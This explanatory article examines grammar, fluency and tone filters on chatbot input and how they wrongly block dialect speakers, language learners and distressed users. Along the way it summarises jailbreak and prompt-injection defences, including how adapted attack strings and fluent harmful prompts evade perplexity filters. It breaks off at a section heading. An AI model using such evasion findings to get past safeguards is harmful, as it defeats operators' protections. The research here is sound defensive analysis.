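# Language-quality gates on user input: how they work, whom they block and when they can be justified

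## What a language-quality gate is and how its errors are counted

A language-quality gate scores the grammar, fluency or tone of a user's message and blocks the message if the score is on the wrong side of a fixed limit. A blocked message never reaches the large language model, the kind of AI program that writes the replies in chatbots and automated help desks. Organisations may want a gate because nonsense input produces useless replies, and because some attacks on language models consist of strings of characters that no person would write. But many people with legitimate requests also write in ways that may score badly, including speakers of dialects, people writing in a second language and some disabled people.

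### One request, written twice

A tenant whose housing benefit is late might write in Standard English, the variety that schools teach and most published text uses: "My housing benefit payment has not arrived this month. Who should I contact?" A tenant who is still learning English might write: "My housing benefit payment not arrive in this month. Who I must to contact?" A benefits officer would understand both messages and give both the same answer.

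Suppose the office's chatbot has a gate that scores each message from 0 to 1 for how garbled the wording looks and blocks anything above 0.7. The Standard English version scores 0.1 and goes through, but the learner's version scores 0.8, so the tenant gets an error notice instead of an answer.

The scores are invented, but checks of this type exist. One gibberish classifier, a model trained to separate meaningful from meaningless text, is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It labels text as noise, word salad, mild gibberish or clean. According to its model card (the description its developers publish with it), mild gibberish covers sentences whose grammatical or other errors make them incoherent, such as "Madhur study in a teacher". By that definition the tenant's message should pass, since its meaning survives the errors. However, Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner*, the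 documentation for an input check that uses this classifier, warns that the classifier sometimes labels valid text as mild gibberish, and suggests raising the threshold when that happens.

### Guardrails, content filters and gates

A guardrail is any separate check on what goes into or comes out of an AI system. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are messages crafted to get a model past its own safety training. It classifies guardrails partly by whether they act before the model receives the message, while the model is processing it, or after the model has written a reply. In the paper's formal description, a guardrail takes in text and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", a stock refusal replaces the model's answer. A language-quality gate acts before the model receives the message, so the model never processes a message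 that the gate rejects.

A content filter is a guardrail meant to judge what a message asks for. It should block a request for bomb-making instructions written in faultless prose, though a language-quality gate would let that request through. It should also allow the learner's question about housing benefit, which the gate stops.

Gates can score fluency, grammatical form or tone. Fluency is usually scored through perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a string of random characters scores very high. Some gibberish classifiers score grammatical form, treating errors as a sign that the text is meaningless. Tone gates use measures of politeness or sentiment, or a toxicity classifier, which is a model trained to score text as rude, abusive or hateful. A claimant who writes "this is the third damn time you people lost my form" may fail a tone check despite perfect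 grammar. Some products combine these categories. Protect AI's definition of gibberish, for example, covers both random strings of words and "sentences laden with grammatical or syntactical errors".

An organisation may install a fluency gate purely for security. Wang and colleagues describe perplexity filters as an early defence that works only against attacks containing unreadable strings. Later guardrails assessed the meaning of a message, and then the intent behind it. A gate that scores form judges a message's purpose by its wording, so it goes wrong when a harmless message is badly worded or a harmful one is fluent.

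### What a gate can do with a message that fails

The score does not settle what happens to the user. The same check can lead to very different outcomes, depending on a setting:

- It can reject the message. Cloud APIM's *Prompt contains gibberish guardrail* describes a check of this kind for an AI gateway. Its default notice names the "gibberish" guardrail as the reason for the block, and the operator can substitute other wording.
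- It can ask the user to write the message again, ideally with some indication of what went wrong. Toolkits use similar words for something else: in Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, "reask" means sending a faulty output back to the language model for correction, and the user takes no part.
- It can rewrite the text and carry on. In the example that Guardrails AI gives, again for model output, a "fix" turns "damn you!" into "you!". The result is clean and no longer means anything, which is a fair warning about automatic repair.
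- It can hold the message for a person. *OneShield* (2025) describes a bot that checks public contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. The bot comments on possible violations of the code of conduct and holds the contribution until a human team has looked at it. That is a check on content, but the arrangement would work equally well for language.
- It can let the message through and only log the score. The developer flowxai offers a gibberish detector whose sample settings flag a message that scores above 0.92 and do not block it.

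A check that only logs is not strictly a gate, because it blocks nobody, but changing one line in a settings file would turn it into one.

Rejection is the harshest of these outcomes. In *PIDS-Bench*, a test of detectors for prompt injection (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions), Shire and Kim (2026) compare rejection with a refusal by the model itself. A user can sometimes recover from a model's refusal by rephrasing, but a block at the gateway is final for that message because the model never sees it. The tenant can type something else, but may have no better version to offer if the first was the best English they could write.

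### Counting the errors

The threshold is the score above or below which a gate blocks a message. The detection rate is the share of attacks or harmful messages that the gate blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are attacks or harmful. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all incoming messages that are attacks or harmful.

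The learner's message does contain errors, so a grammar checker that flags it is correct about the grammar. Blocking the message is still a false positive, because the request is legitimate. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore may not show an operator how often the gate blocks legitimate requests. For example, the gibberish classifier's model card reports 97.4% accuracy, which measures how often the classifier assigned the expected label to its validation sentences. The card gives no rate for legitimate requests blocked.

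Content filters, though not language-quality gates, give some idea of a realistic false positive rate. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of one such filter blocked on average between 3.69% and 5.05% of harmless text queries from real traffic. The table below starts from a 5% false positive rate and applies it to 100,000 messages. The detection rates are invented for illustration.

| | Attacks common (1 in 10) | Attacks rare (1 in 1,000) | Attacks rare, threshold raised |
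|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Attacks blocked | 9,000 | 90 | 70 |
| Attacks missed | 1,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 4,500 | 4,995 | 999 |
| Precision | 66.7% | 1.8% | 6.5% |

The two columns with a 5% false positive rate show the same gate on different traffic, and precision drops from two in three to fewer than one in fifty. Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for real prompt-injection detectors. When one message in ten was an attack, their strongest detector had a precision of 89.3%. At one in a thousand, which they consider realistic, precision was 7.0%, so about 93 of every 100 blocked messages were harmless. An operator who has only seen a detector's results on a balanced test set will not expect precision this low.

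The higher threshold in the last column wrongly blocks about 4,000 fewer legitimate users and lets through 20 more attacks. Some trade-off of this sort is nearly always necessary because the scores of attacks and legitimate messages overlap, so a threshold high enough to let through the legitimate messages in the overlap also lets through the attacks there. In Shire and Kim's results for one off-the-shelf detector, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.002 raised detection from 85.8% to 91.3%, but it also raised wrongful blocking from 21.6% to 32.2% on a set of harmless prompts chosen because they resemble attacks or discuss security. Because this test was deliberately hard, those two blocking rates would be far too high as estimates for everyday traffic.

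Products also fall at different points on this scale. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested content filters on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation filter wrongly blocked 0.2% of the harmless questions but caught 46.0% of the harmful ones. Three other filters caught more of the harmful questions but wrongly blocked between 3.8% and 7.4% of the harmless ones.

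Adjusting the threshold also won't fix every error. On the same hard set, one of Shire and Kim's detectors gave 32.1% of the harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more, with very few prompts in the middle of the range. No reasonable threshold would have classified those high-scoring prompts correctly. If a language-quality gate scored a dialect this way, its operator would need a different check.

A single false positive rate can also hide which writers are blocked most often. Suppose that second-language writers send a tenth of the legitimate messages in the table, and that the gate blocks 32% of theirs and 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is exactly 5%, but second-language writers would have sent about 3,200 of the 4,995 legitimate messages blocked in the middle column.

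### Why a dialect is not a set of mistakes

Standard English is a social norm, and other varieties have grammars of their own, so those blocks do not mean that dialect speakers are writing improperly. The Linguistic Society of America (1997), in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue*, stated that African American English (AAE), a variety that many Black Americans speak, is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", and that calling it ungrammatical is incorrect. For example, according to APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, while "Sue singing" or "Sue is singing" means that she is doing it now. Speakers can also break this rule. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is good AAE, because it describes where such pools usually are. "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" is not, because a single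 pool has a fixed location and cannot be there habitually.

Children know this rule by the time they start school. Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* describes a 1998 study in which Janice Jackson showed five- and six-year-olds a picture of the Sesame Street character Elmo eating cookies and another of Cookie Monster sick in bed without any. Asked "Who be eating cookies?", the children who spoke AAE pointed to Cookie Monster, who habitually eats them, while children who spoke only Standard English pointed to Elmo. When Jackson asked "Who is eating cookies?", the AAE speakers pointed to Elmo. In a message to a benefits office, "My check be late" means the check is regularly late, and a grammar tool that changes "be" to "is" turns it into a complaint about one payment.

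Second-language writers are in a different position because they are often trying to write Standard English, so their departures from it are real errors. Those errors have no bearing on whether the writers are entitled to an answer about their housing benefit.

### How common the gates are

Anyone building a chatbot can easily obtain these checks. Protect AI's toolkit LLM Guard includes gibberish, sentiment and toxicity scanners for user input. Microsoft's model catalogue lists the gibberish classifier, *madhurjindal-autonlp-gibberish-detector-492513457*, as generally available. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* lists 65 ready-made checks of all kinds.

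The availability of these products doesn't show how widely they are used, and some are meant for other purposes. Guardrails AI's *Gibberish Text* and politeness checks are both for text that a language model has produced, and the politeness check by default takes no action when a text fails. Neither is a gate on users unless a developer repurposes it. Surveys of industry practice are too coarse to show how common such gates are. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* covers a survey by the security company Check Point, in which 17% of organisations had broadly deployed runtime controls such as input validation and output filtering, but that figure does not separate out checks on language.

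The number of public services that have switched on a language-quality gate is unknown. An organisation deciding whether to install one, or reviewing one that came with a toolkit, therefore cannot rely on common practice and has to judge the gate by its effects. When is blocking a message for its form a defensible safety measure, and when does it deny particular groups access to a service that others can use?

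## Filters that score fluency and grammar

Ready-made gates measure fluency or grammar with a perplexity filter or a gibberish classifier. Most of the evidence below comes from these gates or their prototypes. Some perplexity research used Wikipedia articles or single example sentences instead of users' messages, so it shows how the score behaves but not how many people a gate would block.

### How perplexity works

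A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model calculates how probable that token was, given the text before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single number. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard formula for a text x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

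The sum runs over all the tokens, and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is also the t-th root of 1 divided by the product of these probabilities. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means every token had a probability of 1. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 100 equally likely options.

Suppose the four tokens of a message have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If the writer misspells one word and this reduces one of the 0.25s to 0.001, the product falls to 1/16,000 and the perplexity rises to about 11.2, about four times as high.

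The same misspelling adds only about 15% in a 40-token message with the same pattern of probabilities, because the formula averages over ten times as many tokens.

| Length of message | Perplexity without the misspelling | Perplexity with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 2.83 | 11.25 | 298% |
| 10 tokens | 2.83 | 4.91 | 74% |
| 20 tokens | 2.83 | 3.73 | 32% |
| 40 tokens | 2.83 | 3.25 | 15% |
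| 100 tokens | 2.83 | 2.99 | 6% |

A fixed limit on perplexity is therefore hardest on short messages, which are common in chat. A single error raises perplexity less in a longer message, but writing more does not help someone who makes errors at a steady rate. If one in four tokens were misspelled throughout the 40-token message, its perplexity would also be 11.2.

The example also favours the filter by leaving the other probabilities unchanged. A real misspelling can make the following words harder to predict. It can also add tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) explains that a string gets its own token only if it appeared often enough in the tokeniser's training data, so rare strings are split into several short tokens.

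### What else changes the score

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives example perplexity scores from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. "This film is good" scores 136.60, "This film is bad" scores 237.38, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97. The extra letter, which would not confuse any reader, raised the score far more than reversing the meaning did.

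Well-written text can score badly too. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) scored 2,786 passages from articles that Wikipedia rates as good or featured. A reliable measure of quality should have given them all similar scores, but passages shorter than 25 tokens varied widely, with most between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages scored lower. One ten-token sentence about the emperor Nero scored 187.9 by itself and 60.6 together with the sentence before it.

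Removing punctuation had a similar effect. When Wang, Deng and colleagues removed only the last punctuation mark from each passage, the average perplexity rose from 169.3 to 279.5, and when they removed all punctuation it rose to 690.2. The scores varied so widely that a few extreme passages may account for much of the rise. Still, many people leave the full stop off chat messages, and the researchers found that short texts were particularly sensitive to its loss.

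Nonsense can get a good score, which for perplexity means a low one. Repeating the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia passage twelve times cut the average perplexity from 411.99 to 4.84. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports a similar case in Chinese, where putting a long run of nonsense words before a sensible sentence lowered the score from 17.21 to 5.85.

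*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity and cause many false positives. A claimant who pastes in a link to a form and a long reference number might be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

These results make sense because perplexity measures how closely a text resembles the model's training data. Alon and Kamfonas point out that GPT-2 learned mainly from web pages that people had selected for quality. The name of a government benefit introduced after 2019 never appeared in those pages, so even a perfectly written question about that benefit may have high perplexity.

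### The first perplexity filters

Perplexity filters for chatbots date from 2023, when researchers had just shown that a program could generate strings that got language models to answer harmful requests. The strings looked like gibberish, so filtering by perplexity was an obvious thing to try.

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 machine-generated attacks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These prompts were often single words or short phrases, and they included misspelled English, words from other languages, mathematics, code and unusual symbols.

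The best single limit Alon and Kamfonas found was about 1,000, which "This film is goodd" would fail. They chose it using a measure of success that gave more weight to catching attacks than to letting legitimate users through. They acknowledge that the right weighting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and an organisation that provides essential services might well choose a different one.

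Alon and Kamfonas concluded that filtering on perplexity alone would block too many legitimate messages, so they trained a classifier that used both perplexity and length. Machine-generated attacks are long because they add a string to a complete request, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity scores were very short. The classifier could therefore let a short, oddly spelled message through and still stop a long one with the same perplexity. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but none of the 23 written by people, because those read like ordinary text.

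Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their filter's limit at the highest perplexity found in a standard collection of harmful requests. The filter therefore let through every one of those requests as originally written, and blocked them only when an attacker had added a machine-generated string. It stopped at least 99% of such attacks on all five language models tested.

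They also tried a version that scores a message in chunks of ten tokens and blocks it if any chunk is over the limit. When attackers adapted their strings to the filter, nearly all the strings got past the whole-message version, but only about 20% got past the chunked one.

Jain and colleagues ran both versions on ordinary instructions to measure how often the filters block legitimate users. The whole-message filter blocked 6.3% of the instructions on average, and the chunked filter blocked 8.9%. Averaging protects longer messages, and chunking removes some of that protection because it scores each chunk as if it were a ten-token message. The results also depended heavily on which language model calculated the perplexity. The chunked filter blocked 2.5% of the instructions with one model and 16.2% with another. An operator who changes the scoring model therefore needs to measure the false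 positive rate again.

Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering "heavy-handed" when used on its own and considered it untenable to lose one in ten legitimate queries. They saw more promise in sending high-perplexity messages to other defences instead of discarding them.

### NVIDIA's rule for length and perplexity

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding guardrails to chatbots, includes two perplexity rules that an operator can switch on. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes how they work and how well they performed. Both rules use a large version of GPT-2 to calculate perplexity, and the library treats a message that fails either one as an attempted jailbreak.

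One rule divides the length of the message by its perplexity and blocks the message if the result is above 89.79. For example:

1. A claimant sends a text with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 30.
2. The rule divides 3,000 by 30, which gives 100.
3. Because 100 is above 89.79, the rule blocks the message.

If the same text had enough mistakes to raise its perplexity to 40, the result would be 75 and the message would pass. Because the rule divides by perplexity, it blocks long, predictable text, and errors help a message get through, which is the opposite of what most people would expect from a fluency gate.

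The rule also can't block a message with a length of 89 or less, because perplexity is never below 1 and so the result can't exceed the length. NVIDIA doesn't state whether it measures length in characters or tokens, but the learner's question about housing benefit passes either way, since it is 75 characters long and has fewer tokens than characters.

People who paste in a long official letter or use a template from an advice centre are more likely to have trouble. Repeated passages would add to the risk because they make a text longer and, as Wang, Deng and colleagues found, lower its perplexity.

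The rule has some logic to it. In NVIDIA's test data, the median score was 47.32 for jailbreaks and 2.40 for harmless prompts, presumably because many of the jailbreaks were long passages of fluent prose. But the two groups overlapped a great deal, and the highest score, 3,418.62, belonged to a harmless prompt.

NVIDIA set the default limit at the average score of the jailbreaks. At that limit the rule detected 31.19% of jailbreaks and had a false positive rate of 7.44%. To see what those rates would mean for a busy service, suppose that it receives a million messages and that 1,000 of them are attacks:

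- The rule catches 31.19% of the 1,000 attacks, which is about 312, and misses the other 688.
- It wrongly blocks 7.44% of the 999,000 legitimate messages, which is about 74,000.
- Precision is 312 divided by roughly 74,600, or about 0.4%.

The rule blocks about 238 legitimate messages for every attack it stops. Staff who reviewed the blocked messages would find so few attacks that they might soon stop checking.

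The real figure for a public service could be better. NVIDIA reviewed the false positives and found that some were mislabelled and many resembled the instructions developers write to configure a chatbot. Members of the public rarely send those, and most questions to a help desk are short. NVIDIA therefore describes the rule as generally safe for simple question answering. But it publishes no false positive rate for such traffic, so an operator would have to measure it. Even if the rate were ten times lower, at 0.744%, precision would be only about 4%.

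### NVIDIA's rule for openings and closings

NVIDIA's other rule calculates the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a message separately and blocks the message if either is above 1,845.65. It applies only to messages of more than 20 words, so it would not check the learner's 14-word question either.

This rule does count high perplexity against the writer, but the limit is so high that ordinary mistakes should seldom reach it. Suppose the last 20 tokens of a message would normally have a perplexity of 100. If six of them instead had a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would rise to about 1,600, which still passes. A seventh would push it over the limit. The rule is more likely to block a message that ends with a long web address, a string of reference numbers or a sentence in another language than one with a few spelling mistakes.

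In NVIDIA's test, the rule caught 49 of 50 machine-generated attack strings, with a false positive rate of 0.04% on the harmless prompts. The false positive rate is impressive, but the detection rate doesn't show how the rule would do on new attacks. NVIDIA set the limit at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so nearly all of them were bound to be caught.

The rule's precision depends on how many attacks are of the type it can recognise. The table applies NVIDIA's published rates to the same million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks. The last column assumes that only 100 of the attacks contain machine-generated strings and that the rule misses the rest.

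| | Length rule | Opening-and-closing rule, all attacks machine-generated | Opening-and-closing rule, one attack in ten machine-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 312 | 980 | 98 |
| Attacks missed | 688 | 20 | 902 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | about 74,300 | about 400 | about 400 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 71% | 20% |

These figures make the opening-and-closing rule much easier to defend than the length rule. An operator who copies NVIDIA's sample configuration will get both. To use only the opening-and-closing rule, an operator could set the length limit too high for any message to reach, since NVIDIA only requires that limit to be greater than zero.

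### Other things to check before using NVIDIA's rules

NVIDIA warns that both rules are only for English and will produce "significantly more false positives" on other languages and on code. It gives no figures and no separate results for second-language writers.

The warning makes sense for openings and closings, because text in another language is often hard for GPT-2 to predict. It is harder to explain for the length rule, where high perplexity helps a message pass. The cause may be the way GPT-2's tokeniser divides some scripts. Zychlinski and Kainan give the example of a three-character Chinese phrase that it splits into six tokens. The second part of a character may be easy to predict from the first, which would lower perplexity. This explanation is a guess, but operators whose users write in several languages should take the warning seriously either way.

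The refusal message doesn't tell users why their input was blocked. In the tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, NVIDIA tests the rules with an attack string, and the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." A legitimate user who got this reply would not know that their wording had caused the refusal, and might conclude that the service doesn't handle their question.

NVIDIA presents the rules as a fast, cheap alternative to having a language model check every message, but their speed depends on the hardware. When the check runs in a separate container, as NVIDIA recommends for live services, NVIDIA reports an average of 115 milliseconds per check with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one. A two-second delay on every message slows the service for all users, including those whose messages pass.

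The rules also "fail open", meaning that if the server that calculates perplexity stops responding, NeMo Guardrails logs the failure and lets all messages through. This is better for users than blocking everyone, but the operator could lose the protection without noticing. An organisation that justifies the gate as a security measure should therefore monitor whether it is running.

### LLM Guard's gibberish scanner

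The gibberish scanner in Protect AI's toolkit LLM Guard uses a classifier from Hugging Face instead of calculating perplexity. The classifier assigns each message to one of four classes. The definitions and examples in this table come from the classifier's model card.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The individual words have no meaning | A string of random letters |
| Word salad | The words have meanings but the phrase does not | "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai" |
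| Mild gibberish | Errors in grammar, word sense or syntax leave the sentence without a coherent meaning | "Madhur study in a teacher" |
| Clean | The words form a complete and meaningful sentence | "I love this website" |

Noise is the only class that is unlikely to include real requests. People used to search engines often type keywords instead of complete sentences, such as "housing benefit late Leeds phone number". A benefits officer would understand that request, but it looks more like the example of word salad than the clean text example.

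The mild gibberish class is the most troubling for people who make grammatical errors. In "Madhur study in a teacher", the missing verb ending doesn't affect the meaning, but the wrong preposition does. Many readers would still guess that Madhur is studying with a teacher, and in a conversation they could ask.

Protect AI's definition is broader than the model card's because it also covers sentences full of grammatical errors, even if the errors don't destroy the meaning. An operator who accepts this definition agrees to block people for bad grammar alone.

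The default settings need checking in the software itself. Protect AI warns that the classifier can label valid text as mild gibberish, which implies that this label counts as gibberish by default and that a message given it can fail. An operator can change the list of labels as well as raise the threshold. The documentation doesn't give a default threshold and the sample code doesn't set one, so an operator who copies the sample will run a gate without choosing, or perhaps even seeing, the score at which it blocks people.

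Raising the threshold lets a legitimate message through only if its gibberish score is below the new threshold, so a learner's sentence that gets a probability of 0.99 for mild gibberish would still be blocked at almost any setting.

### What the scanner's accuracy figure can show

The model card gives an overall accuracy of 97.4%. It doesn't give the error rate for clean sentences, but it contains enough information to work out a range. Its averages are the same with and without weighting by class size, which indicates that the four classes were equally large and that clean sentences made up a quarter of the validation set. The classifier mislabeled about 2.6% of all the sentences. If none of those errors involved clean sentences, the error rate for clean sentences was zero. If all of them did, it was four times the overall rate, or about 10.6%, which is a large difference for a gate.

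Three quarters of the validation sentences were gibberish of some kind, a far higher share than a public service receives. The card also has no information about who wrote the clean sentences. If they were all in edited Standard English, even a perfect score on them would be little evidence of how well the classifier handles writing by learners or dialect speakers.

An earlier project, *Better Gibberish Detection with GPT-2* (2020), used the same kinds of labels, although nothing indicates that its data went into the classifier that LLM Guard uses. Its developer took Wikipedia sentences as the clean examples and made mild gibberish by swapping one or two words in each. A model trained this way learns that encyclopedia prose is clean and that a word in an unexpected position is a sign of gibberish, even though learners of English often put words in unexpected positions.

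That project's test results also depended on the text. Accuracy was 100% on sentences from Wikipedia, but just over 90% on examples the developer had written by hand. The best test included only 11 hand-written examples, which the developer had also used to choose the training settings, so even the lower figure is probably too high. The developer listed detecting brain injury and dementia among the tool's possible uses. If a gibberish detector can pick up signs of those conditions, a gate that uses one could block people because they have them.

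The classifier's age and language are further reasons for caution. The model, *autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457* by madhurjindal, is English-only, and by December 2024 its main files were more than two years old. An organisation should test it on recent messages, including some that contain the names of local places and services, before relying on it.

### Whole messages, single sentences and yes-or-no verdicts

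Two products with similar classifiers can block different people if one scores the whole message and the other scores each sentence. LLM Guard's sample code scores the full text, while Guardrails AI's gibberish check for model output scores each sentence by default, with a threshold of 0.5. In its documentation, the check rejects "Floppyland love great coffee okay." and "Fox fox fox." but accepts "Move to New York City." in the same reply.

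If a developer put that check in front of users and blocked any message with a failed sentence, longer messages would be more likely to be blocked. Suppose the check wrongly fails 2% of one person's sentences and 10% of another's, and that these errors are independent. An eight-sentence message would have about a 15% chance of being blocked if the first person wrote it and about a 57% chance if the second did. Sentence-by-sentence scoring is therefore hardest on people who explain their situation in full, as many benefit claims require, while perplexity over a whole message is hardest on people who write very little.

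According to Cloud APIM, its gibberish guardrail uses a separate language model to check whether the content is meaningful, and the model outputs "true" or "false". Checking for meaning is better than checking for correct grammar, and a capable language model should understand the learner's message about housing benefit. But the operator has no score to adjust, and the instructions to the language model are fixed in the software. An operator could still test the guardrail by sending it real messages from people who write in different ways and counting how many come back as "false".

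### What fluency filters stop

There is strong evidence that perplexity filters stop machine-generated attack strings, but the evidence suggests they don't stop harmful requests written in normal prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that a perplexity detector never flagged fluent harmful prompts. Changing the threshold won't solve this, because fluent attacks score in the same range as ordinary messages.

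There is less evidence for gibberish classifiers. Protect AI says its scanner protects against degraded performance and "exploitation of system vulnerabilities", but its documentation gives benchmarks only for speed, with no detection rate for attacks. To justify using the scanner, a security team would need to measure that rate itself and show that the scanner catches something a content filter misses.

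Some attackers encode their requests so that content filters can't read them. Zychlinski and Kainan tested ways to detect this on about 20,000 English prompts and encoded versions of them. Perplexity, a measure of fluency, did not clearly separate the two groups on its own, but a simpler measure, the average number of characters per token, did. Encoded text breaks up into more and shorter tokens than normal English does. In one example, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 when encoded (2.1 characters per token). With the best limit for each tokeniser, the method classified at least 99% of prompts correctly, and it worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

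This check should be much fairer to people who make grammatical errors. The learner's message contains only common, correctly spelled words. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the message averages 4.7 characters per token, well above the limit of 2.92 that Zychlinski and Kainan used for OpenAI's GPT-4o tokeniser. Heavy misspelling would lower the average, and the researchers did not test the method on learners' writing. They also found that it misclassified Chinese and Arabic as encoded text until they added a second tokeniser. Without that step, the check would block people for writing in their own language.

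## Filters that score tone: politeness, sentiment and toxicity

The ready-made tone gates for users' messages mostly score sentiment or toxicity, and neither is the same as politeness.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Impoliteness is a breach of what a reader expects about how people should address each other. Negative sentiment means that a message is about something bad or expresses an unhappy feeling. Profanity is the use of swear words for any purpose, including emphasis or affection. Abuse attacks, threatens or degrades someone. These invented messages to a benefits office show that each can occur without the others:

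| Message | Impolite | Negative | Profane | Abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send me the form." | To some readers | No | No | No |
| "I am in agony after an accident. I would appreciate an answer about my application." | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Thanks, that was bloody helpful." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "I know where your caseworker parks her car, and I look forward to meeting her there." | Not in its wording | No | No | Yes |

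The office most needs to know about the threat to the caseworker, which contains no rude or unhappy words. A filter that reacts to such words is more likely to stop one of the other three messages.

### How LLM Guard's sentiment scanner works

Protect AI's *Sentiment Scanner* documentation describes a check in the LLM Guard toolkit that scores each message from -1 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive) and flags any that fall below a threshold, which the sample code sets at 0.

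The score comes from VADER, a program that looks up words in a fixed list designed for social media posts. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, the list has just over 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each one out of context, from -4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and VADER uses the average.

VADER adds up the ratings of the listed words in a message and ignores the rest. It then converts the sum, s, into a score with a formula given by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*:

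score = s / √(s² + 15)

The message about the accident contains three listed words. Kelber, in *Sentiment Analysis*, a teaching notebook, prints part of the list, which rates "agony" at -1.8, "accident" at -2.1 and "appreciate" at 1.7. The calculation is:

1. The ratings add up to -2.2.
2. The square of -2.2 is 4.84, and adding 15 gives 19.84.
3. The square root of 19.84 is about 4.45.
4. Dividing -2.2 by 4.45 gives a score of about -0.49.

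With the threshold at 0, the scanner flags the message. The polite second sentence raised the score a little, because the first sentence alone would have scored -0.71. If the injured claimant added "Your website is awesome", the total would rise to 0.9 and the score to 0.23, and the message would pass.

Emphasis lowers a negative message's score further. VADER strengthens a word's rating by 0.733 if the word is in capitals and the rest of the message isn't. Each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to the strength of the total. If the claimant wrote "AGONY" and ended both sentences with exclamation marks, the score would fall to -0.67.

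Lowering the threshold would not separate polite messages from rude ones. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) used VADER to score the openings of prompts written in seven tones. The very rude opening, which begins "Are you completely stupid?", scored only -0.10. A threshold of -0.3 would therefore let this insult through and still stop the claimant in agony.

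The insult scored so well because VADER reverses and slightly weakens the rating of a word that comes soon after "not" or "without". The very rude opening also tells the model not to "mess" the question up and to answer "without any useless commentary". VADER therefore rates both phrases as positive, and they nearly cancel out "stupid". Kumar and Dobariya describe the scores as a light check on emotional tone, not a full test of politeness.

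Kelber's notebook shows the same problem in ordinary complaints. A review that calmly described a product as defective and warned others not to buy it scored -0.23. Another that called the product "garbage" and "a dumpster fire" scored 0.44, probably because it also told readers to do themselves a favour and save their money.

A threshold of 0 is a poor choice for any service that deals with illness, debt, crime or bereavement, because its users have to mention bad things to explain what they need. A threshold even slightly above 0 would be worse, because a message with no listed words scores exactly 0 and the scanner would flag neutral questions too. Most messages in other languages would also score 0, however rude they were, because the list is in English.

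### How LLM Guard's toxicity scanner works

Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* describes a check that uses a trained classifier instead of a word list. The classifier labels each message toxic or not toxic, with a confidence level. A message labeled toxic with 80% confidence scores 0.8, and one labeled not toxic with 80% confidence scores 0.2. The default threshold is 0.5, so at that setting the scanner flags the messages that the classifier labels toxic.

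The scanner can score the whole text at once or each sentence separately. The sample code scores each sentence separately, so longer messages are more likely to fail, as they are with gibberish checks that do the same.

As with its gibberish scanner, Protect AI publishes speed figures but no detection rate or false positive rate. Tests of an open toxicity classifier similar to the one in LLM Guard suggest why an operator should measure both rates. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran the classifier on published test sentences. Some were harmless but looked like hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Others were hateful but had no slurs, swear words or open insults.

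At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 51.8% of the harmless English sentences and missed 42.1% of the hateful ones. It would score a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so no threshold would separate the two groups well. These sentences were chosen to be hard, so the rates don't predict how many everyday messages a gate would block.

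A tenant who reports harassment to a public service may need to repeat what a neighbour shouted, so the report contains the neighbour's abuse. Sabadin and colleagues found that a small guard model, built to judge requests to chatbots, flagged 64% to 66% of the sentences that quoted or referred to hate in order to oppose it. A gate with the same weakness would turn away victims who quote the abuse they are reporting.

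### Which products check the user's message

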